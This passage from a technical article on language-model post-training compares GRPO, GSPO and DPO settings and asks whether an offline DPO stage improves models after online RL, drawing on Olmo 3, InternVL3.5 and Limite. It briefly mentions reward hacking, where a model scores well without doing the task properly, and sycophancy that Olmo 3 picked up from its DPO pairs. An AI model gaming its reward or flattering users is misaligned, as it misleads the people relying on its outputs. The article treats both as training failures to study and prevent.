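The exponent, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, makes this the geometric mean of the token ratios. In a 1,000-token answer, doubling one token's probability raises the mean by only 0.07%, so a developer who switches from GRPO to GSPO needs much tighter clip limits. Chen and colleagues consider this approach well suited to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

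A critic becomes more attractive once the model solves most problems and its remaining failures come from a few bad steps. Limite's first two runs used the group mean, and the third added a critic that could give those steps their own advantages. The developers first trained the critic for 501 updates with the policy frozen. Over the next 59 policy updates, Limite's AIME 2026 score rose from 91.4% to 94.0%. The developers credit both the critic and the stronger starting model, and the run also allowed answers about twice as long.

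### Whether to keep a KL penalty

Olmo 3, Thomson, Limite and the experiments in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) all train without a KL penalty. Dropping it lets the model change more freely and is a sensible default for tasks with reliable automatic checks.

Training with judges also worked without the penalty for Thomson, but its developers had tested those judges carefully. With an off-the-shelf reward model, a small penalty is a reasonable precaution. Lanchantin and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 for GRPO in both maths and chat.

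### Group size

Eight answers per prompt is a good starting point. In maths training, Lanchantin and colleagues' models scored 55.7 on Math500 with groups of four, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with twelve. The errors are 1.2 to 1.4 points, so the results give no reason to use twelve, but they leave some doubt about whether eight is better than four.

Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, meaning that they contain both right and wrong answers to a hard prompt, but they take more compute. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, 19% of groups of four are mixed, compared with 34% of groups of eight and 56% of groups of sixteen. The developer therefore generates an average of about 22, 24 and 29 answers, respectively, for each mixed group. On this measure, larger groups get more out of a limited set of prompts but use compute less efficiently.

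Olmo 3's system replaces groups in which every response gets the same score, which keeps each batch full as the model improves. In a maths test, this made the training loss vary much less.

### How old rollouts may be

Rollouts become stale in two ways. In an asynchronous system, the model changes while answers are still being written. The developer may also split a large batch of rollouts into several updates, so later updates use answers from an older version of the model.

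Thomson allows rollouts from up to five model versions back. Its research tasks vary greatly in length, and its judges need time to score them, so waiting for every answer would leave GPUs idle. The clip needs each token's probability at the time of sampling, which Chen and colleagues record as the model generates the token. Recalculating it later would mean keeping every old version of the model. Even with the same weights, the training software can give slightly different probabilities from the generation software. Olmo 3's developers correct for this mismatch in the 32-billion-parameter model by weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at 2.

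Limite's runs used much older rollouts. In the first run, the trainer made about 19 updates on one batch while the model generated the next, then about 19 more on the new batch. By the end of that batch, the current model was about 38 updates ahead of the version that generated its answers.

The safe amount of delay depends on the algorithm. *VESPO* (2026) tests several algorithms on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, splitting each batch of rollouts into between 4 and 64 updates. With 64 updates, average accuracy was 48.6% for GRPO, 47.6% for GSPO, and 61.8% for VESPO, an algorithm designed for stale data. Even with only 4 updates, GSPO collapsed around step 1,200. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* tests a modified GRPO at a staleness of 1,024, so the practical limit may rise as algorithms improve.

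Asynchronous systems can also bias the data. If the trainer takes groups as soon as they finish, short answers and easy problems enter the batch first. Prignano and colleagues avoided this by waiting for a complete set of groups before dividing it into updates, even though this was slower.

A cautious first run uses one update per batch and a delay of a few versions. The developer can allow more delay later if generation is still the bottleneck.

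### The mix of tasks

Training on one kind of task can worsen performance on others. Olmo 3 reports that when the model was trained only on precise instruction following, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. A run on a mix of tasks reached a similar IFEval score and kept AlpacaEval high, because it also included chat prompts whose answers a judge scored for general quality.

The mixed run had lower training reward in each domain than runs on that domain alone, but its test results were similar or better. The developers suggest that mixing makes the model less likely to exploit a particular reward. Lower training reward is therefore not a good enough reason to replace a mixed run with a specialised one.

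The Olmo 3 team's final mixture had roughly equal amounts of maths, coding, instruction following and chat, with slightly more maths and instruction following. They chose the datasets by training on each separately for 500 to 1,000 steps and watching the test scores. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they also tried starting with maths alone and then switching to a mixture without it, but this worked less well.

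Thomson's developers also vary the difficulty over time. The first RL stage trains single steps, such as summarising a document or writing a report from evidence already collected. In the second stage, the model carries out whole research tasks and is rewarded for the final report.

### When entropy collapses

In maths training, Lanchantin and colleagues found that the average entropy of the next token fell sharply in their semi-online and online runs, with both the DPO and GRPO losses. Average answer length stayed stable, so a developer would have to plot entropy to see the change. Entropy fell less in chat training, perhaps because scores from a reward model are graded and answers can improve gradually. It did not appear to fall in offline DPO, but the researchers measured it on answers the current model had not written, so they could have missed a collapse.

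In experiments with semi-online DPO, entropy was difficult to keep stable even with an entropy bonus, using coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.0005. Raising the upper clip limit, as in Olmo 3, is a simpler measure to try first.

Falling entropy does not always need a remedy, since these maths models became more accurate as their entropy fell. If pass@k on held-out prompts or the share of mixed groups also falls, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and filter the prompts again.

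### When answers become too short or too long

Lanchantin and colleagues saw answer length collapse in maths when they trained with online DPO without refreshing the reference model. Faster training made this collapse more likely. Validation reward fell along with length, so the model was getting worse, not just more concise. Early in training, shorter answers were more likely to be correct, and in the unstable runs the model took this pattern to an extreme.

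Updating the reference model along with the copy that writes answers prevented the collapse. This is slightly surprising because a fixed reference should keep the model closer to its starting point. In the stable runs, answers gradually got longer.

Shorter answers can also be a good result. Limite's mean answer length on AIME 2026 fell from about 32,800 tokens to 19,500 in the first RL run, while accuracy rose from 83.5% to 87.5%. Plotting length and held-out accuracy together shows whether accuracy is rising or falling as length changes.

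In chat, the reward model's bias made answers longer instead. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing checkpoints, which is simple but doesn't stop answers from growing during the run. A developer can also use a less biased reward model or subtract a length penalty from the reward.

The token limit can also affect length. The update in Thomson's first RL stage excludes single-turn answers that reach the limit, so that training does not penalise an answer merely for being long. Olmo 3's developers found no consistent benefit from excluding such answers. When they trained base models directly with RL, the exclusion made batch sizes less consistent and answers longer, since the model no longer learned from answers that ran over the limit.

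### When training suddenly diverges

Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge without warning. They made this less frequent by increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, $m$, and squared gradient, $v$, and changes the parameter by approximately

$$\text{learning rate}\times\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

If a parameter's gradient stays at $10^{-6}$, the fraction is 0.99 with the common setting $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, so even this tiny gradient produces almost a full-sized step. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ lowers the fraction to 0.01. With this larger $\epsilon$, a gradient of $10^{-2}$ still gives 0.99, so the change mainly suppresses steps where the gradient is close to zero and may be mostly noise.

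The researchers used an epsilon of $10^{-4}$ for maths. For chat, they kept it at $10^{-8}$ but clipped the overall gradient at 0.1 instead of 1.0. A larger epsilon slows learning, which a developer can offset with a higher learning rate or a looser gradient clip.

### When reward collapses

Limite's first run trained on old rollouts at about 15 times the usual learning rate. After update 213, the model drifted too far from the version that had generated its training data, and the reward eventually collapsed. Prignano and colleagues explain that as this gap grows, a few tokens with extreme probability ratios dominate the gradient and make it noisy. They kept checkpoint 213, which balanced accuracy and brevity well.

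The second run started from that checkpoint. The developers doubled the number of prompts per update, which cut the updates per batch of rollouts from about 19 to 9. They also tightened the limit on gradient size. Reward rose too slowly at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, so after 73 updates they doubled the rate to $2\times10^{-5}$. Training collapsed again after update 179, and they kept the checkpoint from that update. The new learning rate was higher than in the first run, so fewer updates per batch may still have helped despite the second collapse.

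The obvious remedy was to lower the learning rate, but the developers wanted the model to learn as much as possible from each expensive update. Instead, they ran two short SFT stages on topics where the model was weak. After each stage, they averaged the new weights with those of the preceding checkpoint, to keep the new skills without losing what the model had learned from RL. The third RL run started from the final averaged weights, with about 7 updates per batch and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

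Most developers would do better to lower the learning rate or use fresher rollouts first. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter run lasted 1,400 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and reward rose steadily in every domain. The 32-billion-parameter model was still improving after 2,300 updates. Tracking how far token probabilities have moved since sampling should give an earlier warning of collapse than the reward curve, and frequent checkpoints limit how much training is lost if the run does collapse.

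### When reward rises but quality falls

Over-optimisation is harder to spot because the reward curve looks normal. In a recent example, Lanchantin and colleagues measured a drop in maths scores after chat training. They compared online DPO on maths, chat or both, using GPT-4o to judge the two chat tests.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
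| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths and chat together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training after maths more than doubled the AlpacaEval score, but it wiped out the gain in maths and left the model's maths score 14 points below where it had started. A developer who watched only the chat scores would have missed this loss.

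These results measure harm to a skill that the chat reward did not cover. Because only language models judged the chat answers, the results don't show whether people would have liked those answers less. Having people compare answers from several checkpoints would test that.

Adding tasks with verifiable rewards is the best-supported remedy. Training on maths and chat together kept nearly all the maths gain and slightly improved the chat scores over chat training alone. Training on chat first and then maths also worked well, though that model received two rounds of training. If neither is possible, the developer can track skills the reward doesn't cover and stop training when they start to decline.

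### Is offline training more stable?

Developers often describe offline training as stable and online training as unstable, with good reason. In online RL, a bad update leads to worse answers, and the model trains on those answers in the next update. A fixed dataset can't deteriorate in this way. Offline runs also have fewer settings and cost much less to repeat.

DPO has made preferred answers less likely, halved a model's refusal rate and produced answers in unusable formats. Each of these faults can happen while the loss falls, so a smooth offline run can still produce a bad model. Online RL can avoid some of these faults, as GRPO did in the loudspeaker experiment.

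Online instability also depends heavily on the settings. Limite collapsed with a very high learning rate and old rollouts, whereas Olmo 3's more cautious 7-billion-parameter run improved steadily. The common claim that online training is unstable is a fair warning about compute, since a failed online run wastes far more of it than a failed offline run. But the claim is misleading about the quality of the finished model, because offline failures are often harder to see in the training curves.

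## Whether an offline first stage improves the final model

Developers who run DPO before online RL usually publish a score after each stage. Those scores can rise at every stage even if DPO doesn't improve the final model, because RL might have reached the same final score starting from the SFT model. To test whether DPO helped, a developer needs at least one run that goes straight from SFT to RL.

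With that run there are four models to compare. If $S$ is a model's score and $G$ is the number of points RL adds from a given starting point, the offline stage changes the final score by

$$S_{\text{SFT+DPO+RL}}-S_{\text{SFT+RL}}=\big(S_{\text{SFT+DPO}}-S_{\text{SFT}}\big)+\big(G_{\text{from DPO}}-G_{\text{from SFT}}\big)$$

The first bracket is DPO's own gain, and the second is the change in how much RL adds. DPO can therefore improve the final model even if RL then adds less, as long as RL's gain shrinks by less than DPO's own gain.

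### Olmo 3's four-way comparison

Ettinger and colleagues trained all four versions of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They used delta-learning pairs for DPO and ran 1,000 steps of RL from each starting point. The last two columns show how far the model with DPO was ahead of the one without it.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR | Lead before RL | Lead after RL |
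|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| BigBench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 | +2.8 | +7.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 | +2.7 | −0.2 |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 | +5.1 | +1.8 |
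| AIME 2024 (maths) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 | +5.0 | +3.2 |
| HumanEvalPlus (programming) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| **Average** | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | +2.6 | +2.2 |

DPO improved the SFT model by 2.6 points, and RL then added another 1.4. RL applied directly to the SFT model added 1.8 points. The final model was therefore 2.2 points better with the DPO stage than without it, even though RL added 0.4 points less.

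The DPO model without any RL also averaged 0.8 points more than the SFT model after 1,000 steps of RL, but it scored 6.9 points lower on IFEval. A developer who could run only one of the two stages would therefore have had to choose between a slightly higher average and a much higher IFEval score.

### Which of DPO's gains last

Ettinger and colleagues describe three patterns in how scores changed during RL. On AlpacaEval, which RL did not improve, the DPO model kept its advantage over the SFT model. On OMEGA, a set of maths problems that the RL data explicitly targeted, both models finished at about the same level. On AIME 2025, RL raised the DPO model's score only a little further, and the SFT model nearly caught up.

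The table shows that the lead also narrowed in programming. On LiveCodeBench it shrank from 7.3 points to 2.7, partly because RL lowered the DPO model's score by 1.7 points. But the lead grew during RL on GPQA and BigBench Hard, which together account for half of the final difference in the average.

Ettinger and colleagues say that the SFT model never overtook the DPO model after RL, although it finished ahead on ZebraLogic and IFEval by margins too small to mean much.

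Olmo 3 Instruct shows that RL can also undo some of DPO's work. PopQA tests recall of facts.

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | 7B: + DPO | 7B: + RL | 32B: SFT | 32B: + DPO | 32B: + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

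At 32 billion parameters, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 27.5 points and RL then lowered it by 9.9. At 7 billion, DPO raised the PopQA score, but RL then lowered it to below the SFT score. Neither Instruct model has a published run without DPO, so RL applied directly to the SFT checkpoint might have produced even lower scores on these tests.

Unwanted habits can last through RL too, as the sycophancy that Olmo 3 picked up from its DPO pairs did.

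### How far to trust the 2.2 points

The comparison uses a single evaluation run, which matters most for the large GPQA gap. The released model, which had 1,400 steps of RL after DPO, averaged 46.2 on GPQA over three runs, 4 points below the 50.2 in the table, so the 50.2 may have been partly luck. Without GPQA, the final lead falls from 2.2 points to 1.6, so the result does not depend on it. Repeating the RL training itself from each starting point would show how much the outcome varies by chance.

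Different training prompts probably don't explain the lead, since the SFT model did about as well with the prompts filtered for the DPO model.

A more serious concern is that the full sequence had more training, because it included an extra stage. At Olmo 3's average answer length, 1,000 steps of RL generate about 7.5 billion tokens, and creating the preference pairs takes another 5.9 billion. A developer who had to create the pairs could instead use those tokens for nearly 800 more steps of RL.

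Those steps might close much of the gap. The released model averaged 74.8 on the same ten benchmarks, 0.7 points more than the 1,000-step version. If the SFT model improved at the same rate, 800 more steps would add about 1.4 points and leave it less than a point behind. This is a crude extrapolation from two scores, but it shows why the budget matters. The case for DPO is much stronger for a developer who already has the preference pairs, because DPO then takes little compute.

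The DPO data also included preferred answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model that the run without DPO never learned from. Imitating those answers made Olmo 3 worse, so access to them was not enough to improve it. Still, the comparison can't separate the benefit of an offline stage from the benefit of a teacher.

### InternVL3.5's two-stage training

A second comparison with a run that skips the offline stage comes from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, a report on a family of open models that take images as well as text. They call their sequence Cascade RL. Its offline stage is mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which combines three losses:

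$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}}=w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}}+w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

MPO adds an imitation loss and a BCO (binary classifier optimisation) loss to DPO. The BCO loss trains the implicit reward to classify each answer separately as good or bad. The weights $w_p$, $w_q$ and $w_g$ balance the three losses. The results therefore apply to this combination, and plain DPO might have prepared the model less well.

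The offline data contained about 200,000 pairs. For the online stage, Wang and colleagues selected prompts that the model had answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, based on the answers already in the offline dataset, and added newer data to reach about 70,000 prompts. They then ran GSPO without a KL penalty.

The 8-billion-parameter model was also trained with GSPO directly after SFT, for one or two episodes (the paper's unit of online training). The average covers seven tests of reasoning and maths with images, including the three shown here.

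| Training after SFT | GPU-hours | MMMU | MathVision | WeMath | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.1 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| MPO | about 300 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 47.7 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one episode | about 5,500 | 73.8 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two episodes | about 11,000 | 72.0 | 51.6 | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO | about 5,800 | 73.4 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 60.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that the sequence did better than GSPO with half the GPU-hours, which is true of the two-episode GSPO run. The one-episode run is the closer match because it has the same amount of online training as the sequence. Compared with that run, the sequence used about 5% more GPU-hours and scored 3.0 points higher.

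GSPO added 3.7 points to the SFT model and 4.0 to the MPO model. As with Olmo 3, nearly all of the MPO model's final advantage came from the offline stage, but here RL did not reduce that advantage.

Running MPO before a single episode of GSPO added 3.0 points and used about 300 GPU-hours, while a second episode of GSPO added 0.9 points and used about 5,500. The MPO figure probably excludes the compute needed to create the preference pairs, since the team reused an existing dataset, so a developer who had to create them would save less.

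The lead also varies by benchmark. MathVision and WeMath account for 63% of it, and the one-episode GSPO run was slightly ahead on MMMU. A second episode of GSPO alone raised the WeMath score by 5.2 points, so some of the lead there might disappear in a longer run. On MathVision, the second episode added nothing, and MPO alone scored higher than GSPO.

The same sequence improved models from 1 to 241 billion parameters. At every size tested, MPO added between 1.7 and 3.7 points, and GSPO then added between 2.9 and 9.6 more. Only the 8-billion-parameter comparison shows what MPO contributed to the final model.

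### Does the offline stage make RL steadier or raise its ceiling?

Wang and colleagues also claim that the offline stage makes training more stable. They argue that a fixed dataset reduces reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly, and that stronger models train more steadily online. The argument is plausible, but the scores and GPU-hours don't test it. One could test it by repeating the online run several times from each starting point, preferably at more than one learning rate, and counting how often the reward collapses.

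RL on Olmo 3 Instruct went more smoothly from the concise DPO checkpoint than from the higher-scoring one, so starting from a higher-scoring model doesn't always make RL more stable.

They also claim that MPO raises the ceiling on performance. GSPO's gain shrank from 3.7 points in the first episode to 0.9 in the second, which is consistent with GSPO alone approaching a lower limit, but two episodes are too few to establish where a run would stop improving. The MPO model also trained on prompts that the online stage left out for being too easy or too hard, so broader data may explain part of its lead. There is good evidence that MPO followed by GSPO reached a higher score on a similar budget, but weaker evidence that GSPO alone could never reach that score.

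### Limite's scores depend on the token limit

Limite, the one-billion-parameter maths model, also had an offline stage before RL. Prignano and colleagues first trained it to imitate a 3-billion-parameter teacher, then ran DPO for 140 updates of 128 pairs each. The pairs were the maths portion of the delta-learning data for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

They tested most stages with two limits on answer length, 61,440 and 126,976 tokens. The averages below cover all seven maths benchmarks, and the mean lengths come from tests with the higher limit. BeyondAIME is a set of maths problems harder than those in AIME.

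| Stage | AIME 2025, 61K limit | AIME 2025, 127K limit | BeyondAIME, 61K limit | BeyondAIME, 127K limit | Average, 61K limit | Average, 127K limit | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the teacher | 77.1 | 79.6 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 36,500 |
| DPO | 80.5 | 87.3 | 52.3 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 65.7 | 47,200 |
| First RL run | 85.6 | 85.4 | 65.3 | 66.0 | 64.4 | 65.1 | 28,700 |
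| Second RL run | 87.7 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 64.2 | 63.9 | 25,700 |
| SFT and weight averaging | – | 89.2 | – | 72.4 | – | 70.0 | 34,800 |
| Third RL run | – | 90.2 | – | 74.3 | – | 72.8 | 48,700 |

With the lower limit, DPO seems to have had mixed results. It raised the AIME 2025 score by 3.4 points but lowered the BeyondAIME score by 4.9, and the average barely changed. The first RL run then raised the average by 8.4 points, so apparently all of the improvement in the average came from RL.

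With the higher limit, the results reverse. DPO improved all seven benchmarks and raised the average by 7.8 points, while the first RL run lowered it by 0.6. DPO had made the model better at maths but also lengthened its answers by about 30%, so many of them reached the lower limit before they were finished. On ArXivMath, a set of research-level problems, the average answer was 65,100 tokens, which is longer than the lower limit. RL, which trained with the lower limit, cut the average length by about 40% and kept nearly all of the accuracy.

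The first RL run was still useful, because a model that needs far fewer tokens takes less compute to run. But in the usual table of scores by stage, almost the entire improvement would appear to come from either DPO or RL, depending on the token limit used in evaluation. Developers comparing starting points should therefore test them with more than one token limit and report answer length alongside accuracy.

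Prignano and colleagues report no run that omits DPO, so we can't tell from Limite's results whether DPO improved the final model. RL directly from the imitation checkpoint would have started with shorter answers and might have reached the same score. The effect is even harder to trace because the later stages included two rounds of SFT on new solutions from stronger models, which alone added about 6 points.

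### Studies that answer part of the question

An offline stage can help by teaching the model something that the online reward does not measure. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training models to follow instructions with many constraints. Some constraints are objective, such as producing valid JSON, and others are subjective, such as using an encouraging tone. The offline stage trains the subjective ones and the online stage trains the objective ones.

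To create rejected answers, they remove or reverse one or more subjective constraints in the instruction and have a language model answer the altered version. The result may be a good answer that misses only the encouraging tone. Each preferred answer $y^+$ competes with $n$ such answers at once:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp \hat r(x,y^+)}{\exp \hat r(x,y^+)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp \hat r(x,y_i^-)}$$

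This is the DPO loss when there is one rejected answer. The online stage then uses GRPO and rewards each answer by the share of objective constraints it meets, so meeting three out of four earns 0.75. Hong and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and conclude from ablations that both stages contribute to the final scores. This division of work is consistent with Olmo 3's AlpacaEval result, where DPO's advantage remained because RL did not improve that skill from either starting point.

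*Metis-SPECS* (2025) addresses a different weakness in the Olmo 3 comparison, where the DPO model received extra data. It compares DPO on preference pairs with SFT on the preferred answers from the same pairs, each used as the stage before RL for a model that handles images. Before RL, the DPO model had higher pass@8 and pass@32 on MMMU, and its answers were more varied. Both models had seen the same preferred answers, so the DPO model's advantage came from the rejected answers or from the loss.

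Chen and colleagues also found higher reward@k on held-out RL tasks after DPO in Thomson. Both results describe only the starting point for RL, and an early lead can fade during training, as it did in Shen's experiments.

### Earlier sequences from 2024

Running both stages is an older practice than these comparisons. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied SFT followed by offline DPO and then online DPO on Gemma-2b, a small open model. For the online stage, a judge model ranked five answers to each prompt. OpenLLM is a collection of reasoning, maths and knowledge tests. The version of Arena-Hard here compares answers with GPT-3.5's.

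| Training | OpenLLM | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.67 | 8.8 |
| Offline DPO, 10,000 pairs | 55.31 | 12.7 |
| Offline DPO, 100,000 pairs | 55.96 | 14.9 |
| Offline DPO, 10,000 pairs, then online DPO, 1,000 pairs | 55.32 | 12.7 |
| Offline DPO, 10,000 pairs, then online DPO, 5,000 pairs | 55.31 | 13.4 |
| Offline DPO, 10,000 pairs, then online DPO, 10,000 pairs | 55.32 | 14.6 |

Every online run in this comparison started from the offline checkpoint, so the results show what the online stage added but not whether the offline stage was necessary. With 10,000 new pairs, online training raised the chat score by 1.9 points and left the other tests unchanged. Using ten times as many offline pairs did slightly better on both the chat score and the other tests, so a developer with plenty of unused preference pairs could try training on them offline before moving to a small online stage.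 The online stage generated its answers only once, so the result is weak evidence about the longer online runs that are now common.

Tülu 3 was trained in 2024 with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Hong and colleagues describe the benefit of its RLVR stage for instruction following as modest. Such a small gain could mean that DPO prepared the model well, or that DPO had already achieved most of what RL would have done alone.

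### What a decisive test would hold equal

Published results probably make the offline stage look somewhat better than it is. They come mainly from teams that kept it, and a team that tried it and saw no benefit has less reason to write up the result. A fair test would need several runs that all start from the same SFT checkpoint and end with the same online algorithm, reward and set of candidate prompts. Most of these teams had no practical need for those runs.

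| Run to compare with SFT, DPO and RL | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| SFT, then RL for the same number of steps | Whether the offline stage improves the final model |
| SFT, then longer RL with the same total compute | Whether DPO is a better use of the budget than more RL |
| SFT, more SFT on the preferred answers, then RL | Whether learning from rejected answers helps, or only the extra data |
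| SFT, DPO on the model's own answers scored with the RL reward, then RL | Whether the gain depends on a stronger teacher or on new labels |

The budget should include generating and scoring the preference pairs, and a separate result should exclude this work for developers who already have the pairs. Each starting model also needs its own learning-rate search, because a rate chosen for the DPO model could disadvantage the SFT model. The runs should continue until their scores level off, so that an early advantage that more RL would erase is not mistaken for a permanent one.

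The comparison also needs repeated runs, because the differences are small. If final scores vary between repeats with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With $\sigma=1$ point, a 2-point difference is twice its standard error with two runs per starting point, but a 1-point difference needs eight runs to reach the same ratio. Few teams have the compute for eight long RL runs from each starting point, so it is more realistic to make the comparison on a small model.

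A developer who can add only one run to an existing pipeline should choose the longer RL run from the SFT checkpoint. If the resulting model performs as well as the one from the full sequence at the same total cost, the developer can skip the offline stage for the next model and avoid building its dataset.

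## Other orders and mixtures

One offline stage followed by one online stage is only one way to combine the two methods. Some developers alternate between generating answers and training on them offline, some put offline and online data into the same loss, and some run online RL first. Others skip preference training and prepare the model for RL using a teacher model.

### Repeated rounds of DPO

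Iterative DPO is a series of offline runs, each on new answers from the latest model. One round has four steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt in a new batch.
2. People, a reward model or a verifier score the answers.
3. The developer pairs a good answer with a clearly worse one for each prompt, and drops prompts whose answers all scored the same.
4. A DPO run on these pairs produces the model for the next round.

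This is semi-online training with very long gaps between updates to the copy of the model that generates answers. Generation and training never have to run at the same time, so ordinary offline software is enough. The rounds also need not generate more answers than a single offline run, since four rounds of 50,000 pairs use as many answers as one dataset of 200,000 pairs.

The developer has to choose a reference model for each round. If it is always the SFT model, every round has the same optimum. If it is the latest model, the optimum moves. After $n$ rounds with the same reward, each solved exactly, the policy is

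$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the same as one run with $\beta$ divided by $n$. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the SFT model gives each a probability of one half, and $\beta=1$:

| Round | Better answer, SFT model as reference | Better answer, latest model as reference | KL from the SFT model, latest model as reference |
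|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 73% | 95% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 73% | 98% | 0.60 |

The scorer's mistakes compound in the same way. With $\beta=1$, overrating an answer by 0.3 points multiplies its weight by 1.35 after one round and by 3.3 after four. A developer who updates the reference should keep measuring the KL divergence from the original SFT model, because each round's penalty measures only the divergence from the current reference.

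According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), Meta post-trained Llama 3 in 2024 in six rounds, without online RL. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, sampled several answers per prompt, used the best ones for SFT, and then ran DPO. Each round started from the best models of the previous rounds.

Published results for repeated rounds are mixed. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, they made a chat model much safer but left a programming model below its SFT score. They suit a team that has a good judge but can't run generation and training together, or one whose human labellers work in batches.

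### HyPO: a DPO loss with a penalty on fresh answers

A developer with a fixed set of comparisons and no reward model can still use fresh answers to stop the model from drifting. Song and colleagues designed HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation) to do this. They start from a constrained problem: find the policy with the lowest DPO loss among those within a given KL divergence of the reference model. Since the right limit is unknown in practice, they turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

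$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

At each step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of old preference pairs, then estimates the KL term from new answers sampled from the current model, which don't need to be scored. The KL penalty pushes down the probability of answers that have become more likely than they were under the reference model, in proportion to the log-ratio.

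In the earlier example with an unjudged answer c, the moderate and drifted policies have the same DPO loss but KL divergences of 0.29 and 1.18. With $\lambda=0.1$, HyPO adds 0.029 to the loss of the moderate policy and 0.118 to that of the drifted one, so the moderate policy has the lower total loss.

Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summarisation, using Pythia models and three random seeds:

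| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2.5 points, so the gain is clearer for the larger model. The fall in KL divergence is much larger than the variation between seeds. HyPO also kept the model closer to its reference than DPO did when training lasted five epochs instead of one.

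On chat, HyPO's main benefit was avoiding the drop in MT-Bench score that DPO caused. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 8.10 on this test of two-turn conversations before further training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. Its length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 26.0 to 28.4 with DPO and to 30.7 with HyPO. Both methods trained only the last four layers, so training the whole model could give different results.

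HyPO's summarisation win rate was still lower than published PPO results. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' finding that this kind of penalty does not fully close the gap between offline and online training. HyPO uses the fresh answers to measure how far the model has moved, but they provide no new information about which answers are good.

Song and colleagues emphasise that HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a critic, which keeps memory use close to DPO's. However, it has to generate text at every step. This took little compute for summaries of at most 53 tokens, but for reasoning answers of 15,000 tokens it would cancel out much of the compute saved by training offline. HyPO therefore makes most sense for short answers, when the developer has decent comparisons but no reliable scorer.

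### Offline guidance during online RL

Online RL can also be the main method, with offline data as a guide. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) tested this on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from images and written instructions. The offline data was expert demonstrations, not preference pairs, so the study is indirect evidence about combining DPO with RL.

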